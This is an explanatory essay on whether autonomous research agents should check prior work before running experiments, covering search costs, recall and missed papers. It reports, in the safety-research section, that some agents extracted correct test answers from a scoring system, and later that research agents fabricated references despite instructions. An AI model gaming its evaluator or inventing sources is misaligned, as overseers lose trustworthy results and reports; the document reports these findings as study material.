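# Should autonomous research agents be required to check prior work before acting?

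## What research agents do and what checking prior work involves

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human input. It consists of a large language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Many of these agents work on machine learning, where an experiment is a program that returns a result within minutes or hours. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a system as autonomous if it, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of the research.

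An agent that chooses its own next step can repeat work that somebody else did years ago. To avoid this, it can first check prior work, which here means the papers, preprints, code, forum posts and logged results that existed before it made its plan. In a prior-work check, the agent searches that material before committing resources and decides what the findings imply for the plan.

Checking prior work involves both searching for it and deciding what to do in light of the results. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies ideas from cybernetics to AI agents, describes agents that only search. They collect papers, summarise each one in isolation and never revise their original hypothesis. Some keep retrieving the same cluster of papers that cite one another.

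### The working loop

A research agent starts with a question, makes a plan, writes code, runs it, interprets the result and plans again. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and later the head of AI at Tesla, released a simplified version called autoresearch. It always works on the question of how good a small language model can get in five minutes of training on one graphics processor.

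The README of Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) lists three files that matter. The agent may not change prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and scoring code, but it may change anything in train.py, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. A person writes the third file, program.md, a set of instructions in plain English. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not see in training. Lower is better. The measure does not depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can alter the architecture and still compare runs fairly.

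Public notes on the repository, *karpathy/autoresearch*, summarise the steps. The agent looks at the current code, edits train.py to test an idea, runs it and reads the score. If the score improved, the agent commits the change and starts the next experiment from there. If the score got worse, it resets the file. After a crash, it fixes easy bugs and gives up on deep ones. It then starts again, with instructions never to stop and ask a human whether to continue. At five minutes a run, the agent can do about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

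Karpathy let the loop run for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%. Verdent, a maker of coding tools, lists some of them: a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, regularization in one set of embeddings, and better settings for the optimizer. Verdent judges that a machine-learning researcher would have tried all of these eventually. Other groups have since run the same kind of loop on harder targets. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) covers three training problems, each with its own limit on size, time or accuracy, and no human intervened during the searches.

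### Memory and search

Karpathy's loop has no step in which the agent checks the literature before its first edit. The agent can start anyway because its model was trained on a great deal of writing about optimizers and attention mechanisms, including papers, and it draws on that when it proposes a change. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that tunes models automatically by searching over configurations. According to Kahn, he replied that his system was an actual language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet".

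Another, less visible reason is that somebody had already done much of the looking up. The train.py that the agent inherits contains a working GPT model and two modern optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which together incorporate the results of years of published research. Without that starting point, the same agent would depend far more on what its model remembers.

A model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, so in a field that moves monthly, the model may have no memory of the most relevant paper. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, call the general limit an "internal knowledge boundary" and present search as the way past it. For work published before the cutoff, a model will usually know the gist of a much-discussed method but is less likely to recall details such as a learning rate given in an appendix, and it can produce a plausible wrong number as fluently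 as the right one. Ding and colleagues list the hallucinated citation, a reference that the model made up, among the ways an agent's claim can fail.

A test by SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud machines, shows roughly what an agent can draw from its model's training and what it has to look up. SkyPilot's engineers asked a coding agent to speed up llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary processors. Working from the code alone, the agent tried four small changes to the arithmetic. Three gained less than 1% and one slowed the program, all differences within the noise. The agent then wrote that text generation was limited by memory rather than computation, so faster arithmetic could not help. The principle was probably in the model already and nothing had prompted its use, since the agent stated it without help after the failed runs. SkyPilot's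 description of it as domain knowledge that the agent lacked therefore seems too strong. But training could hardly have supplied the current state of rival projects and of llama.cpp's other versions, so the agent had to look those up.

### Four questions a check can answer

Checking prior work involves four questions, and an agent may need the answer to any of them. People often speak as though it involved only one, whether an idea is new.

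The novelty check is the part of a prior-work check that determines whether someone has already done the work. In the llama.cpp case, the agent found a fork of the project (a separately maintained copy) in which rearranging the model's compressed weights in memory had made prompt processing 2.9 times faster. The main project had already merged the technique, and the agent confirmed that it was active in its own benchmark, so there was nothing to build. Ding and colleagues found a reported method for verifying novelty in only 38% of the 24 runnable systems they examined, though some of the others may do more than their papers mention. The study's coders also agreed less often about novelty than about whether a system had released its code.

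Checking prior work can show whether an idea has already failed. *A-Train* (2026), a system that makes model training more efficient, keeps a log of every patch its agent submits and the evaluator's verdict on it. The evaluator had rejected one patch, a rewrite of a data decoder. The agent recovered it from the log and the saved code, corrected the order in which the decoder delivered samples, and resubmitted it successfully. Without the verdict, the agent might have tried the broken version again. Published papers are a poor source of such information. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which agents did AI-safety research. It points out that researchers typically publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that did not. Agents record their failed attempts by default, and the paper suggests using their logs as a searchable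 record for later research.

*What is the best known method or setting?* *ATTUNE* (2026), an agent that tunes the speed of model training, has a catalogue of the settings it can change. Each entry explains how the setting works, when changing it helps, and roughly how much speed to expect to gain or lose. The agent weighs this against its own diagnosis of the bottleneck, its past runs and the source code. A search for the best known method can support an idea that a novelty check would reject. While studying llama.cpp, SkyPilot's agent noticed that the versions for graphics processors merged two operations into one pass over the data, but the version for ordinary processors did not. The merge was an old idea but new to that version, and its success elsewhere was the reason to try it.

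*What baseline must the result beat?* *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for applied mathematics, has its experiment agent search prior knowledge for baselines, metrics and settings before it writes any code. A weak baseline makes almost anything look like progress. The work of Wen and colleagues shows how much labour a decent one can take. Their problem was weak-to-strong supervision: training a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. They scored methods by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

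PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached 0.23. The agents later reached 0.97, which is impressive because people had put seven days of work into the result it is compared with. The agents were given the baseline code, so people had already found out for them how well the earlier methods worked.

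### From no search to search before every project

Designers disagree about how much an agent should have to check prior work, and their systems range from banning searches to requiring a survey of the field.

*Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests research agents on medical prediction tasks, is at the no-search end of the range. It prints in full an adapted version of Karpathy's instructions, which tell the agent to get a simple baseline working, change one thing at a time, keep a change only if the validation score beats the best so far, and not use the network. The argument for this approach is that when a run takes little time and compute and the score is trustworthy, running the experiment answers the question sooner than reading would. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about Karpathy's loop, which it says works because each run either lowers the loss or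 does not.

The next option is to let the agent decide whether to search. Karpathy's version arguably belongs here, since his agent has internet access but is not required to use it. The argument for this approach is that a capable agent can judge when reading would help, and that a compulsory search gets in the way when it would not. Wen and colleagues found during development that a fixed workflow did worse than no workflow, because it pushed agents into full runs before they had tested the underlying assumption. These results were preliminary, however, and the workflow, which ran from proposing ideas to analysing results, included no literature search. They are evidence against rigid sequences, but much weaker evidence against a single instruction to check prior work before building. *A-Train* similarly gives the agent the necessary artifacts and leaves every optimization decision to it.

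Other systems require the agent to check prior work only when more is at stake. A search takes about the same effort whether the experiment behind it lasts five minutes or a month, so the requirement should apply where a failed run would waste substantial time or resources. For smaller experiments, the agent can simply try things. *AutoRL* (2026) comes close to this arrangement. Its agents review the evidence for a proposed change and test the logic on ordinary processors before an orchestrating agent applies it to the main training run. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) bases the decision to search on the type of work instead of the resources at stake. Its system writes six search plans, retrieves up to 30 papers and ranks them when exploring a new direction, but reads its own code and no papers when refining its best version so far.

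The most extensive form of checking is a survey of the field before every project. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers a field's current literature, datasets and code before it forms an idea and fixes in advance what the main result must show. The argument for requiring a search every time is that an agent cannot tell from memory alone which of its ideas are old, so letting it choose when to search fails in the cases where a search matters most. An early search can also lead the agent to change its question before any work would be lost.

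This disagreement arises partly because the systems do different kinds of work. The systems that never search optimize a single score, whereas PaperClaw is meant to turn a field of study into a finished paper, and no single number can measure whether that paper was worth writing.

### Why it matters now

Research agents have quickly become common. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, counted 139 public code repositories and 101 papers on them by 10 June 2026, though the repositories include benchmarks and libraries as well as runnable agents. The change is sharper inside the companies that build frontier models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic set out to track how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*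 (2026), Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude ran none of the measured work entirely alone. Claude models also did the rating, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution.

Ordinary coding agents are also spreading, but people still do the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically decide what to do while Claude decides how. A person who plans the work can remember relevant prior work or ask a colleague about it. When an agent does the planning, nobody is in a position to do this unless the agent searches for prior work itself.

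Checking prior work matters more in safety research, partly because much of that research has no score. Wen and colleagues picked weak-to-strong supervision because success there is measurable, which they say is not true of most alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend). An agent that keeps whatever improves a score cannot weed out a bad idea when there is no score, so earlier findings become one of the few outside checks on the idea.

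People may also train or release a model based on safety results. The agents that reached 0.97 took five days and cost about $18,000, and a team could easily set its own agents to build on the result. The team would want to know beforehand that some agents in the project had learned to extract the correct test answers from the scoring system, and that one of the best methods made no measurable difference when the researchers tried it on a production model. The researchers reported both facts in a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, so an agent that searched only journals and conference papers would miss them.

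## When a search is worth its cost

Decision theory has a standard measure of what a search is worth before anyone makes it, called the value of information. It is the most a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing, and it is zero if the information could not change the choice. Ronald Howard worked the idea out in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, using a company that bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' bids. With Howard's numbers, learning the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the company's own costs, because the company could then bid just below that rival, while knowing its own costs would change its bid only a little.

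A search is worth doing only if it might lead the research agent to drop or change its plan. A paper that supports the plan may be reassuring, but the agent would have run the same experiment without it.

### The rule

This estimate assumes that an agent will carry out its plan unless a search changes it. Prior work that would change the plan exists with probability p. The search's recall, r, is treated here as the chance that the search finds that work if it exists. The chance of a useful find is therefore r × p. If such a find saves v, by sparing the agent a wasted experiment or pointing it to a better one, the average benefit of searching is r × p × v.

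The agent pays c in fees, tokens and time whatever it finds. It may also come away worse off, if it drops a good plan because of a flawed paper or adopts a published method that does not suit its problem. If this happens with chance m and costs L, the agent should search when

r·p·v > c + m·L

The textbook theory has no m·L term because it assumes a decision maker who weighs every source correctly, so free information never does harm on average. Language models are not that reliable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Access to search made correct answers 24.0% more common on the answerable questions. The correct response to the unanswerable ones was to decline to answer, and search made the models 12.8% less likely to do so. Much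 of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and none of the other eight lost more than six percentage points. So m is probably above zero, but its value for research plans can't be estimated from these trick questions.

A sound paper can also mislead an agent, because methods that worked elsewhere may not carry over to the agent's task. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* describes a system that began a forecasting task with three published designs that had performed strongly in other settings. It used three of its ten budgeted rounds on them, and none of the resulting programs beat the simple baseline.

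### Two illustrations

The numbers in these examples are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose a useful find would save $1 on a five-minute training run. If p = 0.2, r = 0.6 and the search costs $0.30, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.2 × $1 = $0.12. That is less than the cost of the search even before counting the risk of being misled, so the agent should run the experiment without searching.

Real prices are close to these figures. SkyPilot paid about $300 for roughly 910 five-minute runs, or 33 cents each, so $1 is a generous estimate of the saving. But a search can also cost less than $0.30. *Look It Up* (2025) puts the web search built into commercial models at about one cent per query. At that price a search would pass the test if the agent could learn what it needed from the query alone, but reading the papers and working out what they mean for the plan costs more.

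For a $3,000 project with the same p and r, suppose the search costs $5, a useful find would save the whole $3,000, and the search has a 5% chance of misleading the agent into wasting $3,000. The expected saving is $360 and the expected cost is $5 + $150 = $155, so the agent should search. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
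| $3,000 project as above | $360 | $155 | Yes |
| Search costs $100 instead of $5 | $360 | $250 | Yes |
| Recall falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | $120 | $155 | No |
| Chance of being misled rises from 5% to 15% | $360 | $455 | No |
| 15% chance of being misled, $30,000 project | $3,600 | $4,505 | No |

In the original case, almost all of the downside of searching comes from the risk of being misled, and very little from the search itself. Searching stops being worthwhile if recall falls below about 26% or the chance of being misled rises above about 12%. When a good find would save the whole project and a bad one would waste it, the size of the project nearly cancels out. Searching is then worthwhile roughly when the chance of finding something useful (r × p) is larger than the chance of being misled (m). A bigger budget therefore does not by itself justify a search.

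Whether a search is worth its cost depends heavily on what counts as one project. SkyPilot's agent had no reason to search before each of its 910 runs, but one search at the start would have been worthwhile if finding prior work could have saved the session's full $300 cost. Under the same assumptions, the expected gain would have been $36, compared with $20 for the search.

### What the rule leaves out

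An agent can reuse the results of a search, so a $5 survey shared by ten projects costs each one 50 cents, though any mistakes in it can affect all ten. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built a system that stores the lessons from each experiment and the conditions under which they apply. They tested it only within single projects, starting with an empty library each time, and they warn that lessons could do harm when an agent applies them to a different problem.

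The rule also leaves out any harm from a failed experiment beyond the resources the agent used. An agent cannot undo some experiments. For example, once it has tuned a model against a held-out test set, that set no longer gives an unbiased score. Other experiments could harm people or damage systems outside the project. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a run will do $100,000 of damage of a kind described as a risk in earlier work. A search with a recall of 0.6 is then worth $300 for that reason alone, even if the run takes only five minutes and little compute.

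When agents share a cluster, a wasted run also delays the jobs behind it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate the loss from this kind of delay for agents that need answers from the same person. If two agents are waiting and the person is free half the time, the second agent waits two extra periods on average. The loss is that extra wait multiplied by the loss per period of delaying the agent's task. The same reasoning applies to a queue for graphics processors, where v is higher because avoiding a useless run frees the machine for someone else.

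Searching delays the start of the experiment, which raises c. SkyPilot's agent read between batches of experiments, which is one reason it ran far fewer experiments than the agent in the 910-run session. An agent can often avoid the delay by reading while a job runs. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had their agent end its turn as soon as it submitted a job. This saved tokens, but half of the substantive jobs ran for about two and a half hours or more, and the agent could have spent that time reading without delaying the experiments.

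### When to stop searching

An agent that has searched once and found nothing faces the same decision again, with a lower chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. Wang and colleagues give the formula for an agent looking through records for a missing detail. If each search would find the item with chance r when it exists, then after k failures the chance that the next search succeeds is

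p·r·(1 − r)^k / (1 − p + p·(1 − r)^k)

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.6, the first search has a 12% chance of succeeding. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 5.5% after one failure, 2.3% after two and 0.9% after three. For the $3,000 project, a second search would save $164 on average and a third would save $69. A sixth would save less than the $5 it costs, so the agent should stop after five. If every search also has a 5% chance of misleading the agent, it should stop after two.

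The formula treats each search as a fresh attempt, so it overstates the value of extra searches for agents that keep rewording the same query. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites an earlier fact-checking system, FIRE, whose developers found that small models repeated nearly identical queries and that forcing them to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times per question, its accuracy jumped with the first search and peaked at around seven, while the cost kept rising.

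Continuing to search is sometimes better even when the next search is expected to take more time than it saves. According to *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), stopping at that point is optimal if another search can never become worthwhile again. Literature searches can break this condition because a paper that is useless in itself may contain the field's name for the idea or cite the paper that matters. *Agon* (2026), an automated research system, follows such leads by using references, citing papers and new keywords in its next round. In one search, its three rounds found 55, 26 and then 1 candidate papers before it stopped. In under two hours, it had found a closely related earlier paper that people had missed. But Agon stops when new papers run out, however long the planned experiment would take, so it could spend two hours searching before a five-minute run.

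Agents are also bad at stopping a search that isn't helping. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs about unrelated questions. When every result was unrelated, the agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right from memory.

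Telling the agents the stopping rule helped only partly. When the smaller models were told how many steps they had left, they used them all, and doubling the allowance roughly doubled their searches on a failing source without making them more successful. Having the scaffold count useless results and remove the option to search after five worked for every model. A research agent has even less reason to persist than these agents did, because it can run an experiment instead of relying on memory. Developers who want to limit searching should therefore build the limit into the scaffold, not just write it in the prompt.

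### Should every experiment start with a search?

The five-minute example is an argument against requiring a search before every experiment. A critic of such a rule could add that a short experiment is itself a kind of search, and often a better one, because it tests the idea on the agent's own code and data and gives a more current result than any paper. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* reports 1,197 trials in its main runs, and attributes the method's usefulness to trials of limited cost, quick results and a score that the agents could not tamper with. SkyPilot also points to Liquid, Shopify's template engine, where the bottleneck was visible in the source and an agent working from the code alone cut processing time by 53% in about 120 experiments.

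Small experiments can help with expensive projects too. The system of Wei and colleagues checks whether its past results justify a full experiment. If they don't, it runs a small pilot to gather the missing evidence. On 25 machine-learning topics it scored 13.1% higher than the best rival system and used 11.4% fewer tokens, though a language model did the scoring. *PrimeScientist* (2026), which gives agents a policy for dividing effort between research directions, matched or beat a plain experimental loop with fewer attempts. Choosing experiments well can therefore prevent some of the waste that a search is meant to avoid.

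But if the agent decides which experiments are worth a search, it has to estimate p without knowing what it has not read. A pilot cannot fill that gap, because it tests only ideas the agent already has. Runs that each use little compute also add up. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent rediscovered several well-established results during a ten-week programme that used about 2,400 GPU-hours. It got past a long plateau after they gave it access to the literature, but they allowed it to make deeper code changes at the same time, so reading may not explain the improvement.

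A model can badly misjudge its own knowledge. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, how confident it was that it could answer obscure factual questions without searching. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.618 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it answered only about 23% of such questions correctly, most of that gap must have been overconfidence. A statistical correction fitted to questions with known answers reduced the gap to 0.029.

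The same experiment compared search policies, reducing the reward for a correct answer whenever the model had searched. Never searching scored 0.226, always searching 0.213, and letting the model decide 0.283, which rose to 0.293 when the model was given the corrected confidence. Always searching scored lowest because each search took away between 35% and 90% of the reward. Searching raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8%, so always searching would have beaten never searching if each search had taken away less than about 60%. The result is therefore weak evidence against requiring a search before a $3,000 project, where a $5 search adds only a fraction of one percent to the cost.

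Commercial models are better at recognising some gaps in their knowledge. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) mixed common-knowledge questions with questions about news published after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Mistral Small's instructions discouraged searching and a coding error meant GPT-5 mini never received those instructions. More worryingly for research, the two better models relied partly on wording. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well they acted on gaps in their knowledge, they scored about 0.84 when a question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and under 0.6 when it did not. A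 plan to add a layer to a network contains no such cue, even if somebody published the same idea last month.

Training can improve a model's decisions about when to search. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that one existing training method produced a model that searched too much, while penalising searches produced models that searched too little. Training the decision to search as a separate skill worked better than either. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model that chose when to look things up scored 6.4 percentage points higher on mathematics problems than one that never did. It was most accurate when it chose not to search, probably because it searched on the harder problems. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had agents weigh the expected benefit of asking a user a question against the burden of interrupting them. This matched or beat hand-tuned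 rules in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

In all of these tasks, an agent's developers have some way to check afterwards whether it should have searched, but research gives them much less of this feedback. If an agent skips a search and repeats published work, its own results won't reveal the mistake. The cost of a planned experiment is much easier to estimate beforehand than p, so a spending threshold is a more dependable trigger for a search than the agent's own sense that its idea is new. Cheap experiments that could do lasting harm would need a separate trigger. A threshold also doesn't lower m, and if the agent is more likely to be misled than helped by what it reads, searching before its most expensive projects will increase its losses.

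## How agents search and what they miss

The earlier example of a $3,000 project assumed a recall of 60%, and searching stopped being worthwhile below about 26%. In practice, recall depends on a series of steps, and the agent can miss a relevant paper at any of them.

### A search from start to finish

BRED, the system described in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, runs experiments in rounds. Before each round, a language model called the controller decides whether to search the literature for a new line of work, search it for a mechanism to add to the best program so far, refine that program without searching, or stop.

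A search begins with a planner, which is another call to the same language model. The planner receives the task, the controller's goal for the round, a survey of published approaches and a list of everything the system has already tried. It writes six search plans, each with a short title worded like a paper's, which becomes the query.

BRED then compares the query with an index of arXiv, the preprint server, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close a query q is to a document d is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

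similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A system can compute the embeddings of all its papers in advance, so comparing a new query with a huge collection is fast.

The World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind* (2026) describes a user of the bank's research tool who asked what helps households recover from natural disasters. The catalogue had labels for drought and conflict but none for natural disasters, so a search by label could miss studies of floods and earthquakes. Searching with embeddings doesn't require a matching label, but it also returns texts that only seem related, such as a study of classroom tablets in answer to a question about AI tutors.

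BRED therefore takes the 120 closest papers and reranks them with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one candidate together and scores the pair. This is usually more accurate than comparing two embeddings, but the model has to run for every pair, so it is too slow for a whole index. BRED keeps the top 60 and passes on at most 30.

A language model ranks these again, first by relevance and then also by how useful they would be for generating ideas. Its instructions are to ignore date, venue, citation counts and the authors' reputation. BRED downloads papers in that order until it has three it can parse, then writes notes on each one's problem, method, results and limitations. Six plans can bring in 180 papers, of which BRED reads at most 18 in full.

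### What the papers did for one project

One of BRED's tasks was to forecast a standard set of electricity-transformer readings, scored by mean absolute error (the average size of the forecasting mistakes). The simple baseline scored 0.4382. The three opening rounds on published designs got steadily worse, scoring 0.4608, 0.4947 and 0.5443.

Before round four, the controller reviewed these results, concluded that the three designs did not beat the baseline on this task, and set a new goal of modelling how the data channels affect one another. The best program from that round had an error of 0.4226. Three more rounds of additions reduced the error to 0.4172, 4.8% below the baseline.

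Round four also started with a literature search, so the rounds don't show that experiments succeeded where papers failed. The difference was the goal of the search, which the controller had changed because of the system's own failed runs.

Those runs are prior work too, since the term includes logged results. The researchers tested how much of this record the controller needs to read:

| What the controller reads | Forecasting error (lower is better) | Image-classification accuracy |
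|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| The last round only | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| The best program and the full log | 0.4172 | 84.63% |

More history gave better results on both tasks, and the forecasting system with no history tried some directions more than once. But without history, the system also restarted from the baseline every round and could not build on its best program, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of reading the record from the benefit of reusing good code. The differences are also small and appear to come from one run per setting.

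### Not searching, and searching with the wrong words

An agent that never searches has a recall of zero. In BRED's four main runs, 11 of the 36 completed rounds skipped the literature search by design, because the system was refining its best program. This did no obvious harm, since the final best program in all four runs came from a refinement round. Skipping a search is more worrying when the model decides to skip it and misjudges what it knows, as Mistral Small did with recent news.

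An agent that does search can still miss the paper it needs because of how it words its queries. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions, each describing a single arXiv paper for it to identify. When the agent was told to use the whole question as its query every time, on 62% of the questions it answered wrongly and the right paper never appeared in its results. That share fell to 12% when the agent wrote short keyword queries instead.

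The test was easier than a real search in one respect. The system could search the full text of 7,703 papers, and about half of them were correct answers to questions in the wider benchmark. For the rest of arXiv, it could search only titles and abstracts.

Better wording helps much less when the agent does not yet know what it is looking for. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers to reconstruct the early questions behind 207 of their computer-science projects and mark which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. Search systems then had to find those papers among about 191,000, using only the early question.

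The best embedding search placed 48% of the wanted papers in its first 20 results. The best agent whose model could not have seen the finished projects ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and reached 42%. Using that agent's search tool directly averaged about 44%, so the agent's extra reasoning did not improve the results. Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen many of the finished papers in training, reached 51%.

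Rewording the queries made little difference. Having a model write an imaginary abstract and then searching for papers similar to it cut recall roughly in half. The useful papers were no closer to the question in wording or meaning than related papers the researchers had rejected, so a similarity search has no way to favour them. Nearly half of the useful papers came from outside the project's subject area. An agent looking for a technique from another field may first have to work out what kind of technique would solve its problem.

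The 48% recall is measured against papers that particular researchers judged, in hindsight, to have inspired them, so it does not mean that half of the essential literature is missing. In a small check on one project, coauthors picked only 43–60% of the papers the first author had chosen.

### Papers that are missing from the index

A search system cannot find a paper that it does not hold or cannot open, whatever the query. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. People had already collected these articles for a published review, so the researchers knew what a complete search should find.

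Five AI tools received the same request. Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) found 42 articles, and ChatGPT's deep-research mode found 40. Gemini's deep-research mode found 16, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) found 15, and Claude's web interface found seven. Gemini reported finding 35 but listed only 16, so its true count could be higher.

The researchers then ran the two coding agents again after signing in to a university library. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. The models and instructions had not changed, so lack of access explains most of what the agents missed at first.

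Subscriptions were only one of the barriers. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals are free to read after a year, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and before the login Claude Code found none of the collection's 11 articles from those journals. Older articles in another journal were online only as scanned images. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and it returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

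Machine-learning researchers post most of their papers on arXiv, so paywalls are probably a smaller problem for an agent in that field. But an agent that searches only abstracts can still miss a learning rate that failed or a baseline that turned out to be strong, because such details may appear only in an appendix.

Some missing papers also matter more than others. Of the 102 articles, 84 mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing and 18 discussed it substantially. Individual tools found between four and 12 of those 18, or 22–67%. This range is more useful than overall recall for judging whether an agent will find the one paper that should change its plan, and its lower end is below the 26% threshold for the $3,000 project.

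### Papers that the agent sees but does not open

Agents often fail to open the right paper even when it appears in their search results. With keyword queries, Li and Zhao's agent saw the right paper on 88% of questions but opened it on only 40% of those, which works out to 35% of all questions. On 51% of all questions, the right paper appeared, but the agent never opened it and answered incorrectly.

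The agent was more likely to ignore the right papers when they appeared lower in the results. It opened 53% of those that first appeared in the top five, 37% of those at positions 6 to 20, and 21% of those below position 50. But the ranking cannot be the whole problem, because the agent ignored almost half of the right papers even in the top five.

In another setup, whenever the agent tried to search again or answer without having opened a paper, the scaffold opened the highest-ranked unread one for it. The agent looked inside papers 27% more often, but it opened the right one on 199 questions instead of 191, and its accuracy stayed at 24.6%. The 1,720 forced openings reached the right paper on only 22 questions. A rule requiring an agent to read a certain number of papers could likewise make it read more without helping it choose which papers to read.

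When the agent opened a paper, it did not necessarily read the whole text, because the tool returned at most three short excerpts that matched its query. BRED reads papers in full, but only three per plan. In Kim and colleagues' test, the best embedding search put 21% of the papers wanted for a project's central question in its top five results, 37% in its top 20 and 58% in its top 100. If BRED's searches perform similarly, many useful papers rank below the ones it reads.

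Checking more search results eventually turns up few additional studies. The World Bank tested its system on trials that earlier reviewers had included in 29 systematic reviews. Using a language model to check the 1,000 closest matches found about 83% of these trials, and checking 2,500 found 85%. All of the trials were already in the bank's database, so the figures don't account for relevant trials the database lacks.

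### References that do not exist

An agent can also cite a paper that does not exist. The problem was severe in early chatbots. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) asked three models to reproduce the reference lists of medical reviews. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rate was 28.6% for GPT-4, 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard.

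Research agents that can search still fabricate references. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simple scaffold called ResearchArena and had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each. The agents were instructed to search the literature before proposing an idea and to cite only real, verifiable papers. Codex fabricated references in 8% of its papers, Claude Code in 36%, and Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding agent, in 72%.

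These percentages count papers with at least one bad reference, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones, which count individual references. If every paper had 30 references and errors were independent, a bad reference in 8% of papers would mean an error rate of about 0.3% per reference, 36% would mean about 1.5%, and 72% would mean about 4.2%. The true rates depend on how many references the papers had and how the errors cluster. ResearchArena also counted real papers with wrong bibliographic details as fabricated, a lesser fault than inventing a source. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

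In a prior-work check, an invented paper can do more harm than a missing one, because it might lead an agent to drop a good plan. Invented papers are also among the easier failures to catch, since software can look up each reference in a database. ResearchArena's reviewers found a fault that such a lookup would miss. All three agents tended to use older baselines in their experiments, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones.

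### What nobody has published

No search can find prior work that researchers never released, such as the failed experiments they tend to leave out of their papers. An agent that finds no record of its idea therefore cannot tell whether the idea is new or several people have already tried it and given up.

This limits recall. If researchers publish one in five (an invented figure) of the failures that would change an agent's plan, a perfect search of everything published would find only 20% of them. Raising that limit takes better records, because better search tools cannot find what was never published. In BRED's three poor forecasting rounds, well-regarded designs did not help on one particular dataset, a kind of result that seldom reaches a paper. BRED kept these rounds in its log, with a diagnosis for each program that failed to run.

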